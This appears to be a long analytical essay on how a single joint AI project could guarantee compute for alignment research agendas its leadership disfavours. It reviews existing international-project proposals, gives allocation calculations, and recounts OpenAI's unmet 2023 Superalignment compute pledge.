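# Guaranteed compute for minority alignment research inside a single joint AI project

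## What a guaranteed compute allocation is, and why compute rather than staff or money

A guaranteed compute allocation is a rule that sets aside part of an organisation's computing power for a named purpose and bars managers from reassigning it at will. Here the purpose is alignment research, the study of why AI systems might not do what their developers intend and how to prevent that. The argument for such a rule starts with how disagreement among alignment researchers would change if one organisation took over the work that competing companies do now.

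At present, a researcher whose managers refuse her the chips for an experiment can resign and take the idea to a competitor, or raise money and start a company. A joint project would close both routes. Such a project, which nobody has yet built, would be a single national or international organisation that does all or most frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) for its members. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways policymakers could steer computing power towards beneficial ends. It also lists concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through its hardware. When a researcher has nowhere else to go, the project's control over her experiments is one small form of that concentration. This control matters most if the project's leaders hold the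 wrong theory of alignment, because the people best placed to find the error might be the ones without chips.

An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own account of why AI systems might not do what is intended and how to prevent it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for example, try to work out which computations happen inside a model, because they think dangerous tendencies may be detectable there even when the model's answers look fine. Researchers on AI control assume that a model may be working against its users, and they design monitoring and restrictions to keep it from doing serious harm anyway. Agent foundations researchers want a mathematical theory of goals and decisions before they trust any particular training method, and how much compute helps develop such a theory is an open question. A minority agenda is any agenda that the project's leadership does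 not favour and would not fully fund by choice, so an agenda's status can change when the leadership does.

Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train, run and study AI models. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Training adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and whoever holds the weights can run, inspect and retrain the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Researchers can search a series of checkpoints for the point at which a behaviour first appeared.

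### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has to specify how much compute the minority team gets, which models it can access, who allocates the compute, and what protects the allocation from preemption. If a promise omits one of these, leadership could keep it to the letter and still leave the team with little it can use.

The amount is usually a percentage, which is meaningless without the total it is taken from. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development during one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes the chips that serve customers. According to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least 66 percent of the company's compute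 bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the same split held in July, 6 percent of research compute was roughly 4 percent of all compute.

The date on which the base is measured matters even more. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. If a charter reserves 5 percent of the chips a project owns on its founding day, and the project then grows at that pace, the reserve will be about 0.3 percent of the project's chips after two years. A reserve defined as a percentage of all compute in use would grow with the project.

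Model access is a separate matter because weights, unlike chips, are easy to share. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use does not use them up. The main training run loses any chip-hour that goes to the interpretability team, but sharing a copy of the weights has little effect on the main programme beyond some added risk of theft. Leadership therefore has different reasons for refusing each, and a rule about chips does not cover weights. A control team with ample compute but only last year's model could not test its safeguards on the current one.

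The allocator is the person or body that decides which teams receive the reserved compute. If the project's research director is the allocator, she can give all of it to safety work she already wanted to do. She could then report full compliance because the project had reserved the promised amount, even though minority agendas had gained no compute.

Preemption is taking reserved compute back for a more urgent use, temporarily or permanently. Some power of this kind is hard to argue against, since a project may face a real emergency. A guarantee can specify who declares the emergency, for how long, and whether the project later returns the compute (restoration), with or without something extra for the delay. If the rule omits these points, the reserve is weakest whenever chips are scarce.

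### Compute, headcount and money

A charter could instead promise minority teams a number of staff positions or a budget. The argument for promising compute starts from how AI companies spend their money. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three companies for which it could find data, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
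|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9,700M | $314M | $312M |
| Compute for research and training | $4,100M | $142M | $183M |
| Compute for serving users | $2,700M | $38M | $9M |
| Staff | $2,900M (includes other costs) | $48M | $72M |
| Other | not separated | $86M | $48M |
| Compute as share of total | 70% | 57% | about 61% |

All three companies spend more on compute than on everything else combined. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their IPO filings. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's projections, and it calls them somewhat speculative.

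Anthropic has since published its accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. Compute was therefore about 53 percent of operating costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a compute bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That is about 57 percent of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses reported in Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. The 2025 estimate of 70 percent may rest on different accounting, so the apparent fall since then is weak evidence of a real decline. Compute's share has stayed above half in all the available figures.

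Compute's large share of spending shows where a manager under pressure would look for savings, but it does not prove that compute is what holds research back. There is better evidence that chips are scarce. Digitec reports that Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, yet the company's share filing describes demand for compute as consistently exceeding supply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as an example to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to building more capacity. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the supply of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, is growing by a factor of three to four a year, and demand by a factor of about ten. The brief warns that the two numbers are hard to compare directly, but the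 gap is wide.

An outsider with a large grant can still rent AI chips today because the leading developers do not control the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Whether outsiders could still rent chips alongside a joint project depends on how its members set it up. If they place all large clusters under the project's control, a minority team with a budget can buy compute only from the leadership that turned it down. If they leave an outside market in place, the budget keeps some value, but the amount of compute it buys changes with prices. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in 2026, so a fixed sum bought roughly 23 percent fewer hours.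 Renting chips also would not give the team the project's newest weights.

Guaranteeing headcount fails for different reasons. An auditor can count posts but can't easily tell whether the people in them are any good, or whether their manager has quietly put them on other work. Researchers without chips also cannot run large experiments. This matters because experiments, rather than final training runs, take up most research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with what it cost to train the models they released. The final runs made up 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went on trials at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. A minority team with staff but no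 compute is shut out of this larger portion, which researchers use to find out which ideas work.

Compute has practical advantages as the resource to guarantee. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can regulate it: large clusters are detectable, their owners can exclude users from them, the quantity is easy to measure and verify, and few companies control the supply. They had in mind states overseeing companies, and only some of these reasons apply to a rule inside one organisation. Detectability hardly matters when everyone knows where the data centre is. Measurability is still useful, since an auditor can compare the chip-hours in the scheduling records with those in the charter. The ability to exclude users also matters. Anthropic's filing says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not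 disclose how it decides the split. In a joint project with the same arrangement, leadership could deprive a team of compute by changing a setting in the scheduler, but a rule applied in the scheduler could also protect the team's share.

### Chips without people

There is a serious case against centring the guarantee on compute. Chips are useless without data, algorithms and people who know how to use them, and Sastry and colleagues, though they focus on hardware, treat human expertise as necessary to every other input. Their example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors contributed a new idea but used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available. A minority team of six theorists with 10,000 chips and no engineers might leave most of the chips idle.

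Idle chips would also put the guarantee at risk, since managers could cite them as grounds for taking the reserve back. Even well-staffed research teams waste capacity in ways that large training runs do not. Denain and Wu mention waits between runs, failed jobs and time spent debugging. A rule that withdraws unused compute would therefore need to compare minority teams with other research teams, because they would look wasteful next to a large training run however good their work was.

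Part of this objection may be weakening, because compute has begun to provide research labour as well as experiments. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of its research compute in that same July week, twice the share of safety work. According to an October 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. A small team with chips and access to good models could have those models do much of its engineering. But researchers who suspect that the project's models are untrustworthy have reason to hesitate before letting them write the tests.

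The objection is right that compute alone is not enough, and a workable guarantee would probably have to include the right to hire some engineers. But this does not show that posts or money would be a better core for the guarantee. A team that has chips but no engineers can recruit them if it has permission. If the team has engineers but the project controls the supply of chips, it can only keep asking the project for them.

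### A project with a million chips

Suppose a joint project has 1,000,000 chips, each equivalent to an Nvidia H100, the processor Epoch AI uses as its standard unit. This is a modest assumption. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's frontier lab just under one million. If the five leading developers had merged then, they would have started with about 6.1 million.

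A 5 percent reserve of the project's one million chips is 50,000, which gives five minority teams 10,000 each. If the project trains its next flagship model on half its chips, 500,000 of them, for 90 days, each team has one fiftieth as many chips as that run. A single team would need more than twelve years to accumulate the 1.08 billion chip-hours the run uses. All five teams together would need about two and a half years, and by then the flagship model would be long out of date.

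Ten thousand chips is still a great deal of compute. They supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year, which would cost between $131 million and $263 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume ($1.50 to $3.00 an hour). MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, and both used it to develop and release their own models. Each minority team would have about the research compute of a small AI company. It could train models of moderate size from scratch and run large numbers of experiments on them, but it could not check whether a finding from those models holds at the scale of the flagship.

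An allocator has to choose whether to split the compute equally. Epoch AI says that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run "dozens" of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. If "dozens" means 24 to 48, each run takes about 21,000 to 42,000 chips, so no team with 10,000 could match that pace. Giving one team 30,000 chips and the other four 5,000 each would make one such run feasible, but this would halve the other four teams' shares.

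Given the same numbers, leadership would be tempted to preempt the reserve. Adding all of it to the flagship run would raise the run from 500,000 chips to 550,000 and, if speed rose in exact proportion, finish it about eight days early. Five teams would have to stop work for nearly twelve weeks. A director in a close race with a rival country might think this trade obviously worthwhile, and without a rule against it, she could go ahead.

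Access to the finished model would help the teams more than a larger reserve would. Doubling the reserve to 10 percent would still leave each team with one twenty-fifth of the flagship's hardware. A team that receives the flagship's weights does not have to repeat the 1.08 billion chip-hours that produced them, and can use its 10,000 chips to run the model, probe it and retrain copies.

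## What existing plans for a joint AI project say about compute and research diversity

The most detailed of several published plans for a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, which ends with a draft treaty. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls his project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that ran a shared network of communications satellites.

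The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European AI institution named after CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues made the case for it in *CERN for AI* (2024), and a follow-up by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, *Building CERN for AI* (2025), sets out how it would work. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggest an AI Safety Project, a large international laboratory for safety research, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

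| Plan | Who controls compute | Who chooses research directions | Compute reserved by rule | Protection for dissenting research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, by a vote in which the US has a majority | Not specified; probably the company hired to build the AI | None | None |
| CERN for AI | The institution's leadership | Director of Research, with outside advice | At least 25% for foundational research | Long programme terms, but no rule for disfavoured agendas |
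| Allied partnership | US government, with partner companies | US government, after consultation | None | Culture of debate, whistleblower protection |
| AI Safety Project | The project's leaders | The project's leaders | None within the project | None |

Only MacAskill's and Belfield's projects would eventually replace most of the competing laboratories. CERN for AI would compete with American companies, and the AI Safety Project would study models that other organisations had built. A researcher who fell out with the leadership of either of these last two projects could still look for work elsewhere.

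### Voting in the Intelsat draft

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Together they would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AI.

Each member's share of the votes would match its share of the equity. The United States would have 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the United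 States would otherwise refuse to join, and because it makes decisions faster.

Major decisions need two thirds of the vote. The draft treaty lists nine kinds:

- which company to hire
- what constraints to place on the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a country that wants to join
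- whether a non-member is in good standing
- how to enforce the project's agreements
- whether to amend the treaty

A separate line requires the same majority for the project's responsible scaling policy, which would govern how development proceeds. Neither that line nor the list mentions how compute is divided among research teams. A lawyer could argue that the list is incomplete because the word "include" introduces it, but the treaty then leaves all other decisions to a simple majority. The treaty fixes only the location of compute, with half on US territory and half in other founding countries.

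A minority team that lost its chips would therefore have little basis for an appeal. If every other member wanted to reserve 5 percent of compute for interpretability and the United States did not, the proposal would fail by 52 votes to 48 at best. The United States could also create such a reserve with its own votes and abolish it a month later. A lasting guarantee would need a clause in the treaty.

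The choice of company probably matters more to alignment researchers than any later vote on chips. If members hire a company whose leaders believe in one agenda, they in effect choose that agenda for the whole project. Hiring the company requires a two-thirds vote, so the United States would need about 15 percentage points of support from other members.

That protection could fail because companies that buy equity get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and the treaty counted only equity that carries a vote, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass a major decision alone. The main text of MacAskill's note would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree, but the treaty text omits that condition.

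Researchers outside the project would keep some freedom, because members need the project's approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A team with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (roughly 40 percent of an H100's rated speed), would take nearly eight years to reach that threshold, so it would not affect most alignment experiments. Outside researchers would lack the project's newest models, though, since MacAskill wants to split the encrypted weights among the founding members. The project could also change the threshold, and doing so is not on the list of major decisions.

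Compute could be scarcer inside the project than the project's size suggests. Under Forethought's plan, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a lead big enough to allow slower, more careful work at dangerous moments. Until the project had that lead, these training runs would compete with every research team for chips.

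MacAskill describes the note as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. He thinks most of the gains would come from combining a monopoly on AGI development with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. He does not discuss how researchers inside the project would share its resources.

### How CERN for AI would choose its research bets

In the European plan, Juijn and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI trustworthy, so any single ambitious approach has a real chance of failing. They want "multiple, targeted, research bets" spread over 3 to 10 work programmes. Their examples include mechanistic interpretability, systems with mathematical proofs that they stay within set limits, and "neurosymbolic" designs, which combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. Another programme might build systems that imitate human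 reasoning closely enough for people to predict what they will do.

The plan calls for about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI processors, on at most five campuses. Juijn and colleagues would have the institution's leadership divide the compute. An equal split, which they do not propose, would give each programme between 20,000 and 67,000 superchips. One reason they give for buying so much compute is the need to run several bets in parallel. Running the bets one after another would cost less at any given time, but they think it would leave Europe too far behind to catch up.

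Petropoulos and colleagues base their process for selecting programmes on that of ARPA, the US defence research agency. Applicants answer an open call or propose work on a problem that the institution has announced. A successful applicant becomes a Programme Director on probation and spends three months refining the plan. The Director of Research appoints a panel of independent experts, who give advice during those months and then recommend whether the leadership should approve the programme. An approved programme runs for five to seven years, with outside reviews at agreed checkpoints. Its director can award grants, hire people and choose partners with little interference.

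Some of the selection criteria would help unpopular ideas. The Centre for Future Generations wants programmes that universities and companies would be unlikely to pursue without the institution, and bets large enough that the whole effort would be worthwhile even if only about 10 percent of them met their goals. A risky idea would have a better chance under these criteria than under a rule that rewarded steady results. But the criteria would not help an idea that industry neglects if the Director of Research also thinks it is hopeless.

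The Centre would commit at least 25 percent of its resources, covering both compute and staff spending, to "foundational" research, the science behind reliable and transparent AI. This is the plan's only numerical guarantee, and it is meant to keep money and chips from drifting towards applications with quick results. If the minimum applied to compute alone, it would reserve a quarter of the planned hardware, or 50,000 superchips.

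Reserving 25 percent for the foundational category would protect alignment research from product development, but would do less to protect one alignment agenda from another. The category includes interpretability, provably bounded systems and more reliable reasoning. A Director of Research who believed only in interpretability could satisfy the rule by spending the whole 25 percent on it and nothing on the other two.

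Their supporters would have few ways to reverse such a decision. The Executive Director could overrule the Director of Research but also appoints her, so the two may well agree. A Mission Alignment Board of outside experts would advise on the first set of programmes and carry out audits, which it would publish in part. A board of national representatives could replace the Executive Director but would stay out of daily operations. Petropoulos and colleagues have a good reason to keep politicians at this distance, since governments with power over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. But this also leaves a rejected research team dependent on an executive who has already turned it down.

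A programme would be safer once approved, because its term of five to seven years could outlast a change of leadership. Its director would also report almost directly to the top leadership, which could not add layers of management without the national representatives' permission. A minority agenda would therefore be most at risk during selection and at the checkpoint reviews, where the expert panel reports to the same Director of Research who appointed it.

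### Access and debate without a compute share

Ho and colleagues would give the AI Safety Project large amounts of compute, skilled engineers and access to leading models. They rely on exceptional leaders to direct these resources at the most important questions, but set out no procedure for a researcher who thinks the leaders have picked the wrong ones. They also expect the project to have difficulty getting the models, because it would need the agreement of companies that fear theft.

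One solution Ho and colleagues propose is to match researchers' access to what their work requires. People who test a model's behaviour can often work through an API, an interface that returns the model's answers without revealing its weights. Mechanistic interpretability researchers need the weights, but Ho and colleagues think they may not need the newest model. An older model would not suit teams that have to work on the current system, such as control researchers testing their safeguards.

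Belfield considers three ways for allied governments to share decisions: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by financial contribution. He thinks all of them risk either gridlock or a vote that goes against the United States, so he expects the US government to make the main decisions and to consult allies and companies without giving them formal rights. They could still object or withdraw their money and support, options the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit".

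Individual researchers would find it harder to leave as the partnership grew. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot and later merging the remaining private and national projects into it. During that later phase, manufacturers could sell the most advanced chips preferentially, and eventually only, to the partnership for a specified period. A company might negotiate good terms before joining, but its employees would have fewer rival laboratories to move to afterwards.

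Belfield recognises that secrecy can suppress disagreement. He gives the example of the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when American fears of falling behind the Soviet Union encouraged an arms race. To reduce this risk, he recommends a strong internal culture of debate, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. These measures would help researchers get a hearing for evidence they already have, but would do less for someone who needs several thousand chips to find out whether a suspected problem exists.

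### Would merging laboratories narrow alignment research?

One argument that a joint AI project would reduce research diversity is that it would remove competition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists reduced innovation among the likely effects of centralising AI development. Competing companies also have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A merged project would lose those incentives, along with many of the outside experts able to expose its mistakes. The paper is mainly about political power, but losing independent critics would affect research diversity too.

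The opposing side's best reply comes from Juijn and colleagues, although they were arguing for a new European institution rather than a merger. They say that private companies are "mostly copying each other's strategies" because few can risk an unfamiliar approach. If that is true, merging five laboratories with nearly the same research programme would lose little variety. A single public project that deliberately funded a mix of approaches might even support a wider range of work than the companies do now.

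The plans do not measure how similar the companies are, although this affects how likely an unusual agenda is to find a backer. If each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of backing the agenda and they decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 67 percent. If they all follow the same judgement, it is 20 percent, the same as for one merged project. If they follow a common judgement four times in five and decide independently the rest of the time, it is about 29 percent. In that last case, shared judgement removes most of the advantage of having five companies.

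The comparison depends on how much compute the agenda would receive. If five companies decide independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of giving the agenda 1,000 chips, it would get 1,000 chips on average. A merged project with a 20 percent chance of giving 5,000 chips would provide the same average, but the agenda would get nothing four times out of five, compared with about one time in three with separate companies. Merging would be better only for work that 1,000 chips could not support.

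A joint project could also increase the total amount of alignment research while reducing its range. Companies in a close race may neglect safety, and MacAskill argues that a monopoly would leave more time to deal with misaligned systems. The extra time should appeal to people who think the main approach to alignment is roughly right but short of time, while those who think it may be fundamentally mistaken have more reason to worry about losing the alternatives.

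A compute guarantee is meant to preserve both the extra time and the alternatives. A serious objection to any such attempt, from Forethought's 2024 note, is that checks inside a single project are matters of policy, so the project can abandon them more easily than a company can escape its competitors. The note asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. It concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but stresses that this is very uncertain and that the difference between good and bad designs matters more than the number of projects.

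It also suggests a design that would preserve some competition. The central project could do only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing, and would have to share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alignment researchers would still have more than one possible employer. However, this design would weaken central control over powerful models, and that control is a large part of what supporters of a joint project want.

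### When a leadership would fund a view it doubts

The project's leaders might give a minority agenda some compute even if no rule required it, because each additional chip usually helps an agenda less than the one before.

Suppose a project divides a fixed amount of compute for alignment research between two agendas. The leadership gives a share *s* to the agenda it favours and the rest, 1 − *s*, to the other. It believes the favoured agenda's chance of success is 0.3√*s* and the other's is 0.1√(1 − *s*). With all the compute, the first would have a 30 percent chance and the second 10 percent. Because of the square roots, doubling an agenda's chance takes four times as much compute. Suppose also that the agendas rest on rival theories of which at most one is correct, so the leadership can add the two chances.

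At the best split, moving a little compute in either direction brings no gain. The favoured agenda's chance rises at a rate of 0.15/√*s* as its share, *s*, grows, and the doubted agenda's chance rises at 0.05/√(1 − *s*) as its share grows. Setting these rates equal gives √*s* = 3√(1 − *s*), and squaring both sides gives *s* = 9(1 − *s*). So *s* is 0.9, and the doubted agenda gets 10 percent of the compute.

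| Share for the doubted agenda | Chance that one of the two succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 31.6% |
| 20% | 31.3% |
| 36% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 28.3% |

The leadership gains only 1.6 percentage points by funding the second agenda, but the results are almost the same for any share between 5 and 20 percent, so a charter would not need to set the share exactly. The assumption about rival theories matters more. If both agendas could succeed independently of each other, some of the second agenda's successes would be redundant, and its best share would fall to about 5.5 percent.

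Voluntary funding is also very sensitive to the leadership's opinion. In this model, the best split is proportional to the squares of the two estimates, so estimates of 0.3 and 0.1 give a ratio of nine to one. If the leadership thought the second agenda had only a 2 percent chance of success with full funding, it would give that agenda about 0.4 percent of the compute.

A guarantee could help here. Suppose the leadership believes the 2 percent figure, but a charter forces it to give the agenda 5 percent of the compute. If the leadership is right, the rule lowers the overall chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points. If the true figure is 10 percent, the rule raises that chance by about 0.9 points. On these numbers, the guarantee is worth having if there is more than about a 30 percent chance that the leadership has made this mistake. An outside body writing a charter might reasonably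 put the chance that high for an unsolved scientific problem, even though the leadership would not.

The calculation so far assumes that even a tiny amount of compute is useful. This is often false, because an experiment may need a certain number of chips to produce any useful result. Suppose the second agenda achieves nothing below some minimum share, and above it the original formula applies. A minimum under 10 percent changes nothing. If the minimum is between 10 and 36 percent, the leadership should give the agenda exactly that minimum, which is more than it would otherwise choose. If the minimum is above 36 percent, the leadership should give it nothing. At 36 percent, the favoured agenda keeps 64 percent of the compute, and the two agendas' chances are 24 and 6 percent, which add up to the 30 percent that the favoured agenda could reach alone.

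The cutoff is much lower if the minimum is all used for set-up that produces no results of its own, such as rebuilding a training system before the first real experiment. Only compute beyond the minimum then counts towards the second agenda's chance of success, so the leadership would give that agenda no compute if set-up needed more than 10 percent of the budget.

These limits can rule out important research. Suppose the million-chip project described earlier gives alignment research 50,000 chips in total. The best share for the doubted agenda is then 5,000 chips, and the 36 percent cutoff is 18,000. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that Belfield gives as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny, would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days at the chip speed assumed above for the Intelsat threshold. That is above the cutoff, so the leadership would refuse to fund an agenda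 that depended on such a run.

Counting chip-hours over a full year changes the answer. Because the run lasts only 90 days, it uses about 16 percent of the alignment budget's chip-hours for the year, which is below the cutoff. The same leadership would therefore agree to the run if the team could save up its chip-hours and use them all at once.

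## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that a research team receives the share of compute its leadership promises. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised alignment research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. Less than a year later it closed the team at the centre of the promise, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received close to that amount.

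### What OpenAI announced

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced their new Superalignment team. The team aimed to work out within four years how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work on aligning those smarter systems.

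The post words the promise in two ways. In the summary at the top, OpenAI mentions the new team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the main text, it spreads the same 20 percent "over the next four years" and devotes it to the general problem of aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but adds that many other teams should contribute.

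Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Readers could easily form different ideas of the amount. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which leaves out the words "to date" and so could mean a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027.

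### Refused requests and the end of the team

The main evidence about what happened next comes from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune magazine (Kahn 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Superalignment, which had about 25 members at the end, got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests, although the team's total compute budget was far below the promised 20 percent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

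All six sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back such shares from former employees who criticised it. People close to a disbanded team may be inclined to blame management, and Kahn's article gives no figure for the compute the team received. But all six said it was far less than 20 percent of what OpenAI had in July 2023, and Leike publicly complained of the same shortage.

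Kahn's six sources disagreed about when the team began to have trouble getting compute. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never resumed his work at the company. Five of the sources said the team had more difficulty getting compute after this, while the sixth said it had been short from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win it its allocation. If the five are right, the team's access to chips depended partly on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues. The sixth source's account would mean that the team lacked compute even when it had the chief scientist's support.

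In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked more ambitious ideas, but nobody knows what those ideas would have achieved.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they "reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote of his team's last months, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other posts.

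The company presented this as a way to bring alignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that defence seriously but accepted that critics had good reason for doubt. Alignment researchers working beside the people who train new models may see problems earlier and have more influence over how their colleagues fix them. But the reorganisation left no team whose compute anyone could compare with the promise.

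### OpenAI's later account

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps the company was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute safety research actually received. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years. Because the senators had asked for a figure only if the answer was no, Kwon avoided that part of the question by answering yes.

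Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its compute "to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. Kwon likewise maintained in his letter that the company had never meant the compute for a single team.

The dispute came up again in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes internal memos, some by Sutskever, that alleged a pattern of deception. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary on a website for programmers, the investigation found that Superalignment had received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. The summary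 doesn't specify what total the percentage is based on or give evidence for it, so the figure deserves less weight than Kahn's first-hand reporting.

The percentage is given without a base, and the choice of base could change it about threefold. Suppose the team had 1 to 2 percent of all OpenAI's compute when it closed, ten months after the announcement, and that this total had been doubling every six months. The total would have grown to 3.2 times its July 2023 level, so the team would have had about 3 to 6 percent of the July 2023 amount, still less than a third of the promised 20 percent.

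Altman's published response was more general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him defending his changes of position by saying that AI is a field "where things change extremely quickly". A leader may well have good reasons to revise a research plan, but a guarantee that lapses with each revision doesn't protect a minority team when it needs protection.

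### A fixed stock in a growing company

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, which fixed the size of the reserve. Suppose the company had 100,000 chips then and its total doubled every six months. The table compares a fixed reserve of 20,000 chips with one that stays at 20 percent of the current total.

| Time since the promise | Total chips | Fixed reserve | Fixed reserve as share of total | Reserve at 20 percent of current total |
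|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 6 months | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10% | 40,000 |
| 1 year | 400,000 | 20,000 | 5% | 80,000 |
| 2 years | 1,600,000 | 20,000 | 1.25% | 320,000 |
| 4 years | 25,600,000 | 20,000 | 0.08% | 5,120,000 |

After *t* years, the fixed reserve's share is 20% × 2^(−*t*/*d*), where *d* is the total's doubling time in years. If growth is smooth, the 20 percent reserve would supply about 46 times as many chip-hours as the fixed one over the full four years.

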